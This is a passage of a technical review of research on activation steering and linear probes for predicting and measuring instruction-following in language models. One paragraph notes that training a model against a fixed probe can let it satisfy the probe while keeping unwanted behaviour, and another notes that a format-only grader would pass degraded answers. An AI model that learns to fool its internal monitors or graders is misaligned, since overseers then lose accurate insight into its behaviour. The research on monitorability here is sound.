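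Choosing features by their output score roughly doubled how often the target words appeared. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues report an improvement of two to three times, but this is partly because they compare against lower scores from an earlier study. In their own runs on Gemma-2-9B, selecting features this way raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Prompting alone scored about 1.07.

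He et al. chose features by what activates them, which may be why steering required so many features and worked only in the last layers. Training a compliance probe has a similar weakness, because it selects a direction that predicts whether the model will comply without testing how steering along that direction changes the answer.

### Oversteering

*Oversteering* means steering a model so strongly towards an instruction that the rest of the answer gets worse. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, address this with DIRECTER, which adjusts the steering strength at every token. DIRECTER multiplies the key vectors of the instruction's tokens by 100, which changes how much attention they get, rather than adding a direction.

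At each step, the method accepts the steered model's top token only if the unsteered model gives it at least half the probability of the unsteered top token. For example, if the unsteered top token has a probability of 0.40, a steered token with an unsteered probability of 0.25 is accepted, but one with 0.10 is rejected. After a rejection, the method steers half as many layers and tries again. If no token is accepted, it uses the unsteered prediction.

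The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval and on maths problems that also required a particular format. PASTA and SpotLight are the older methods that increase the model's attention to the instruction.

| Method | IFEval prompts followed | Maths format followed | Maths answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
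| PASTA, default | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, default | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With its default settings, SpotLight produced almost perfect formatting but more than halved the share of correct answers. This would have counted as a success under a grader that checked only the format. DIRECTER avoided the trade-off, but putting worked examples in the prompt also avoided it and matched DIRECTER on the maths problems without steering.

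DIRECTER's gains on IFEval were smaller in other models, ranging from 0.3 points in Llama-3.2-1B to 3.2 in Qwen-2.5-3B. GPT-4o-mini rated Llama-3.1-8B's text about as highly with the method as without it, and generation was about 16% slower. When Kang and Kim scaled random prompt tokens instead of the instruction, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the full method. Scaling random tokens therefore produced about two-fifths of the average gain, although the random result varied by about a point between runs.

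### When steering fails

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that a probe can predict compliance from a real signal even when steering along its weights does nothing. They gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible requirements, such as JSON and plain text, and used programs to check which one the answer followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, which usually followed the user, a discriminant on the model's state at the end of the prompt predicted which side the answer would follow with 97% accuracy on balanced data. A classifier given only the type of conflict, which side made which request and the style of each prompt reached 80%.

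The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of readable answers. The discriminant separated the outcomes best at layer 12, but adding it there raised the figure to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four other probes from the same layer, one trained on each conflict, raised the figure to 53.0%. Testing only the most accurate probe would therefore have understated how much control the model's state at that layer offers over the outcome.

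Steering can also fail because the layer, position or strength is wrong, or because the direction lacks a consistent effect. *Contrastive activation addition*, a common method, uses a mean difference as D. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that this method works better when the individual differences behind the average point the same way, and worse when the two groups of states overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that better-separated groups were easier to steer, but its evidence is only correlational.

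A genuine signal may also be too weak to overcome a competing one. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying that they did not know the answer to a trivia question. On questions the models had got wrong, this raised the rate of such replies by 18 to 44 points when the models' answers varied between samples. Steering along the same direction raised the rate by only 2 to 5 points when a model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

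*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone. If steering fails with directions from several methods, at several layers and strengths, the signal is less likely to affect whether the model follows the instruction. A single failed attempt with a probe's weights is only weak evidence of this.

### When steering works

Successful steering shows that changing the hidden state along a direction can change the answer, but not that the model's compliance normally depends on that direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a direction that can steer a model as a "control handle", and calls for further evidence before treating it as a variable in the model's computation.

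Many different directions can have the same effect. For a small change, the shift in the model's output scores is approximately:

Δ(scores) ≈ J(αD)

J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the scores are to each number in the state. If J turns some other vector u into zero, then D and D + u have the same effect, whatever the length of u, provided the approximation holds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this result. It also reports tests on five traits in two model families, in which adding perpendicular vectors to a steering direction did not detectably change behaviour. Successful steering with D therefore does not show that the model uses D rather than D + u.

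The effect of steering may not be specific to the behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models with vectors that represent a task, and compared them with vectors of the same length for other purposes. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544, lower than three of the wrong vectors, which scored 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector scored 0.175 in Qwen, so a random control like Heo and colleagues' would have made the right vector's effect look specific.

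The same study changed which output label stood for which answer. The unsteered models adapted to the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse when the labels changed. This suggests that the vectors did not work simply by giving the model the task's rule.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran every conflict both ways round, which helps show whether a direction favours the system prompt or just one format. A direction that favours the system prompt should produce JSON when the system prompt asks for JSON and plain text when it asks for plain text, while a direction that favours one format would help in only one of these cases. Steering worked both ways round for lists and opening words. For JSON and verb tense, it worked in one arrangement and left the other near its floor, as expected if the direction favoured a format.

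The paper reports system compliance above 65% in six of the eight arrangements. Together with the individual figures it gives, that implies an equally weighted average of at least 59%, which is higher than the reported 53.0%. Either the paper's quality filter removed more answers from the arrangements where steering worked, or one of the figures is wrong.

The average of four probes may combine four unrelated directions, each specific to one conflict, rather than represent a general preference for the system prompt. Using the same vector to steer the model on some of the benchmark's other 37 conflicts would help distinguish between these possibilities.

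A convincing steering experiment on a direction that predicts compliance would use new prompts and compare the direction with vectors of the same length taken from other instruction types. It would both add and subtract the direction, and subtracting it should reduce compliance. The change should be no larger than the natural gap in activations between successes and failures on the same type of instruction, since a much larger change may force the output in a way that never happens in ordinary use. Nobody appears to have run all of these checks on one compliance probe.

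## Whether internal signals can measure instruction-following without grading outputs

A probe might measure how often a model follows instructions even if steering along the probe's direction changes nothing, because measuring the rate does not require knowing why the model follows them. In principle, a developer could run a probe on a million prompts and estimate the failure rate without reading any answers, but current probes can't do this reliably. They can help people choose which answers to check. To estimate a failure rate from a probe's predictions, however, developers need to know how often the probe is wrong, which they can learn only by grading answers.

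### Three senses of independence

An internal signal can be independent of output grading in three senses:

- Its score comes before the output.
- It uses different evidence, such as hidden states instead of the text of the answer.
- Its errors differ from the grader's.

A probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt gives a score before the response is written and uses different evidence from the grader, but it can still reproduce the grader's errors because it was trained on the grader's labels. For example, IFEval's strict check fails an email if the required postscript is in bold. If a model usually bolds the postscript in advertisements, a probe trained on the strict labels could learn to predict failure for advertisements. Its predictions would look accurate against the strict check, but both would wrongly fail emails that include the required postscript.

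Random grading errors make a probe look worse than it is, unlike systematic errors that the probe has learned, which make it look better. Suppose half of the answers comply and the grader mislabels a random tenth of all answers. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.74 against the grader's labels.

Language-model graders can be far less accurate than a program. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate how well answers followed their instructions, from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with IFEval's program checks. For Llama-2-7B-chat, compliant answers averaged 7.10 and non-compliant ones 6.56, with a standard deviation above 3 in both groups. The researchers interpret the small gap as a sign that this model's mistakes were subtle. But it also means that GPT-4's ratings barely separated successes from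 failures, so a probe trained on them would mostly learn something other than compliance. Newer graders are probably better, though the judges that Xu and colleagues compared still disagreed about identical responses.

People could check some of the answers themselves to find out whether a probe's errors differ from the grader's. Suppose they find 20 failures that the grader passed. A probe that normally catches 70% of failures should flag about 14 of them if its errors are independent of the grader's. If it has learned to treat such answers as successes, and it wrongly flags 25% of successes, it should flag only about 5.

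### Labels that might avoid the grader's errors

Labels from a checking program, such as IFEval's, avoid the errors of a language-model judge. But the same program can also grade outputs in everyday use, with almost no compute and much more accurately than a probe. A probe would be most valuable for requirements that no program can check, such as a friendly tone. Training it on checkable requirements and then applying it to tone would require transfer between instruction types, and the first compliance probes performed close to chance on types absent from their training data.

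Another option is to write answers that deliberately follow or break an instruction, so that each answer is labeled without a grader. The labels are accurate only if the writer follows or breaks the instruction as intended. Like Rocchetti and Ferrara's study, this method can't be used to forecast from the prompt whether the model will follow the instruction.

For agents, the label can come from the results of their actions rather than from a judgement of their text. For example, a simulated shop can record which item the agent bought. The shop's rule for which item is correct can still be wrong, but its errors are unlikely to depend on how persuasively the agent writes.

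*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) suggests a similar approach for code. If the instruction is to avoid an outdated library function, a parser can detect whether the function appears, and the task specification shows whether the model had any reason to use it. The second check matters because a model that never needed the function would pass the first without following the instruction.

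People could also grade a small sample of answers and keep it for testing only. If a probe trained on a judge's labels matched the human grades on answers the judge got wrong, the probe would not have learned at least some of the judge's errors. This test would not remove the judge's errors from the training labels, but it would show how many of them the probe had learned.

### From flags to a failure rate

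Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts and fails 10% of them. A probe flags 70% of the failures and 25% of the successes. Of its 295 flags, 70 are failures and 225 are successes, so only 24% are correct. If the probe's scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is about 0.80, similar to that of the first compliance probes on familiar instruction types.

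The share of flagged answers, 29.5%, is almost three times the true failure rate. A developer who knows the probe's error rates can correct for this. Let π be the failure rate, s the share of failures the probe catches, f the share of successes it flags by mistake, and q the share of all answers it flags. Then:

q = πs + (1 − π)f

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.295 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.10, which is the true failure rate. The formula works for any failure rate, as long as s and f stay the same. The table shows what happens if they change while the developer keeps using 0.70 and 0.25. The true failure rate is 10% in every row.

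| Change in the probe | Answers flagged | Failure rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 10% |
| Catches 60% of failures instead of 70% | 28.5% | 8% |
| Flags 35% of successes instead of 25% | 38.5% | 30% |
| Flags 15% of successes instead of 25% | 20.5% | −10% |

False alarms matter most because there are nine times as many successes as failures. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds two points to the estimated failure rate. If a new instruction type raised the false alarm rate from 25% to 35%, the developer would conclude that the model failed three times as often as it did.

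The estimate is also imprecise when nothing changes. With 1,000 prompts, its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%, even if the developer knows s and f exactly. Grading 88 randomly chosen answers would be equally precise and would not depend on assumptions about the probe. Running a probe takes little compute, so the developer could narrow the interval by using more prompts, but this would not correct an error in f.

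The formula is almost useless on unfamiliar instruction types. Again assuming normal distributions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 that flags 25% of successes would flag only about 31% of failures. The developer would then divide by the difference, 0.06, instead of 0.45, and the standard error with 1,000 prompts would be about 23 percentage points.

A probe that mainly recognises the instruction type might also miss improvements in the model. If a new version learned to obey prohibitions that the old one broke, the probe might still flag them all, and the estimated failure rate would not fall.

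It is safer to use the probe to decide which answers to grade. In the example, checking flagged answers finds failures 2.4 times as often as checking answers at random. To estimate the overall rate, the developer should grade random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers, and then weight the results:

failure rate = 0.295 × (rate among flagged) + 0.705 × (rate among unflagged)

This remains valid even if the probe's errors change, because the graded samples measure both rates directly. The saving is modest, since grading about 80 answers (38 flagged and 42 unflagged) would be as precise as grading 100 at random. A better probe would save more grading, and even a worthless one would not bias the result, though it would save nothing.

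### Thresholds on new data

AUROC doesn't depend on the flagging threshold, so a probe can keep the same AUROC on new data while its error rates change. Suppose every score in the example rises by 0.29 standard deviations because the new prompts are worded differently. The ranking and the AUROC of 0.80 stay the same, but the probe now flags 35% of successes and 79% of failures. With the old error rates, the formula would give a failure rate of 32% instead of 10%.

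Evidence from probes for harmful requests shows that thresholds should be tested separately. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts from XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models developed from the same base: the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

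The quality of the ranking changed little, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts, which the probes had not seen in training.

However, with their thresholds fixed on XSTest, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful. Whether this is an increase depends on the false-alarm rate on XSTest's own safe prompts, and OR-Bench's prompts are intentionally difficult. Even so, developers could not use the number of flags as a count of harmful requests. A compliance probe could similarly mistake prompts the model would follow for ones it usually fails.

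The study also tested whether the probes used evidence beyond the prompt's wording. On XSTest, they beat a classifier given only the prompt text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On the second set, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. Where it is 0.03, the probe adds little to what the prompt text already provides, even though its input is hidden states. Compliance probes need the same comparison before anyone claims that they use evidence beyond the prompt's wording.

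Using a probe's score as a training target can make the score unreliable, because a model can learn to satisfy a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. However, in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), continually updating the probes led to real improvements in harmlessness and honesty.

### Probes and the model's stated confidence

If a model could say whether an answer followed the instruction, nobody would need access to its hidden states. Heo and colleagues compared six ways of getting such a judgement from the same four models as in the first compliance study:

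- Stated confidence is a score from 0 to 9 that the model gives an answer.
- P(true) is the probability that the model picks "A" when asked whether the answer (A) follows the instructions or (B) does not.
- Normalised p(true) is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), which removes the probability of other replies.
- Perplexity measures how improbable the answer is per token.
- Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer.
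- Mean token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next token.

On the models' own IFEval answers, none of the six measures worked well, with average AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.61. The highest was for sequence probability in Llama-2-13B-chat, where perplexity scored only 0.44. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat length. Sequence probability falls with each additional token, while perplexity averages over the tokens. Failed answers tended to be longer, which gave sequence probability an advantage.

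This advantage depends on the instruction. When the instruction restricted punctuation, Llama-2-7B-chat's failures averaged 246 tokens and its successes 49. When the instruction involved keywords, Mistral-7B's successes were longer than its failures, at 281 tokens compared with 249. A method that relies on length could therefore do well on one mix of instructions and badly on another.

Stated confidence also partly reflected the quality of the answer. Llama-2-7B-chat gave an average score of 7.42 to good answers that broke the instruction, and 7.00 to poor answers that followed it. This is probably partly because the model was prompted to score "overall performance", although the paper describes the score as the model's confidence that the answer follows the instruction.

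To control for these factors, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write compliant and non-compliant answers of similar length, and kept only those it rated highly for quality. In one set, the non-compliant answers broke the instruction completely, and in another they broke it only slightly. For a résumé that had to include "friends" and "Hanson", the obvious failure contained neither word and the subtle one contained only "Hanson". A third, "realistic" set used answers of natural length from five language models. All four models then judged the same answers.

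The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' hidden states, using 70% of the answers. The table gives AUROC, averaged over instruction types.

| Model | Obvious errors, stated confidence | Obvious errors, probe | Subtle errors, stated confidence | Subtle errors, probe | Realistic, stated confidence | Realistic, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
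| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The probes clearly beat stated confidence on obvious errors and on the realistic answers, but not on subtle errors. For every model, at least one of the six simpler methods matched or beat the probe on subtle errors. For example, perplexity scored 0.60 for Llama-2-13B-chat, and normalised p(true) scored 0.62 for Phi-3-mini. On the realistic answers, sequence probability reached 0.61 to 0.63 because it reflects answer length, so the probe had a large lead over the best simple method only for Phi-3-mini.

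Some of the averages rest on very few answers. The realistic set contains only 12 answers for instructions about language, and Phi-3-mini's probe scored a perfect 1.00 on the few left for testing. Without that instruction type, the probe's average falls from 0.72 to 0.68.

The scores by instruction type for the six simpler methods are also doubtful. The 12 language answers are seven successes and five failures, which form 35 success-failure pairs, so the AUROC can round to 0.61 or 0.63 but not to the 0.62 reported for sequence probability in two of the models. These scores may have pooled several instruction types, in which case they are not quite comparable with the probes' scores.

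Heo and colleagues suggest that the models' hidden states hold more reliable information about compliance than the models' answers do. This fits the results on obvious errors, but the probe also learned from several hundred labelled examples, while the models received none and had to answer a vague question. A fairer test would ask the models specifically about the instruction and adjust their scores using the same labelled examples.

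These probes almost certainly classify answers already given rather than predict whether the model will comply. The paper doesn't state which token position the probes used, but the controlled set supplies both a compliant and a non-compliant answer to the same kind of prompt, and a hidden state from before the answer could not distinguish them. The probes are therefore another way to grade outputs, using hidden states, and a poor one for subtle errors, which IFEval's programs are designed to catch.

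### When self-report beats the probe

Agarwal found the opposite ranking in a study that aimed to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never to use garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar in recipes. The training prompts did not mention this rule, so the model had to learn it from example recipes or from rewards. After training, about 90% of its ingredient lists left out all five, compared with 4% before.

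Agarwal then trained probes on 900 dishes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out, and tested them on 100 other dishes. The best linear probe was right 81.6% of the time and the best nonlinear one 83.8%. Asking the model which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy.

The baseline makes both results less impressive. Recipes in the probe data left out heavy cream 94% of the time and garlic only 19% of the time. A predictor that always gives the usual outcome for each ingredient would be right 77.4% of the time, so the best probe gained only 6.4 points over that baseline. All of that gain came from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that the probe may have recognised the cuisine instead, since a Scandinavian salmon dish would not contain soy sauce whatever the rule was.

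If 81% of the recipes in the probe data contain garlic, at most 19% can be free of all five ingredients. But the paper reports that the successfully trained models wrote fully compliant recipes at least 93% of the time, so the probe data seem to come from a model that had not learned to avoid the ingredients. If so, the experiment compares ways of predicting which ingredients a recipe will contain, and provides little evidence about predicting compliance.

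Self-report's lead over the best probe is also small, at 20 of 500 predictions, and chance could account for some of it.

Self-report probably did well because answering the question required the model to do part of the task in advance. A model that lists the ingredients for a dish has done most of the work of choosing them for the recipe. Self-reported confidence scores, by contrast, barely predicted compliance in Dong and colleagues' tests of two Qwen models. A developer could use the same approach for other instructions by having the model write a short draft or outline. Someone or something would still have to check the draft, so this method still relies on grading output, though it takes less work.

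Other kinds of self-report did much worse. When Agarwal asked the trained models to list ingredients that they would avoid but a traditional chef would use, they named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. A model can thus follow a rule in almost every answer without being able to state it, so asking a model about its rules is a poor way to measure whether it follows them.

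### Stopping failing agent runs early

A probe can be useful without giving an accurate failure rate if its mistakes do little harm. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop AI agents early when they were likely to fail, which saves the computation needed to finish the run. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two simulated environments. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by combining others, and in WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

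After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action. If the predicted risk of failure is above a threshold, the run stops. The main danger is stopping a run that would have succeeded, so the developer chooses what share of successful runs must pass all six checks. The threshold for each check can't be set separately, because the total share depends on whether the checks stop the same runs. Two checks that each stop 2% of successful runs will together stop 2% if they stop the same runs, but 4% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched over combinations of thresholds and tested each combination as a whole.

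The table shows the percentage of generated tokens the method saved when the target was to keep 90% or 95% of successful runs.

| Environment and model | Saved at 90% | Saved at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 13.6 |
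| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 41.5 |

The share of successful runs that survived was close to the target in every case. The hidden states also provided information beyond what an observer could see from outside. With Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, at the 95% target, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used only simple features such as error messages and token counts. A more sophisticated behavioural monitor might close some of this gap.

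These probes predict failure at the whole job, which can happen even if the agent follows every instruction. They may also work partly by detecting hard jobs, as other predictors of agent failure do. This is acceptable when the goal is to save tokens, but the successful runs lost may be concentrated among the hardest jobs, where successes are rare and most valuable.

The method still depends on graded runs. To guarantee with 95% confidence that at least a share ρ of successful runs survives, a developer needs at least this many successful runs that were not used to choose the thresholds:

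n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(ρ)

A 95% guarantee therefore requires 59 runs and a 99% guarantee requires 299, provided the method stops none of them. The guarantee holds only for runs like those in the sample. For new kinds of jobs, Ruan and colleagues say the developer must update both the probe and its thresholds using newly labelled data.
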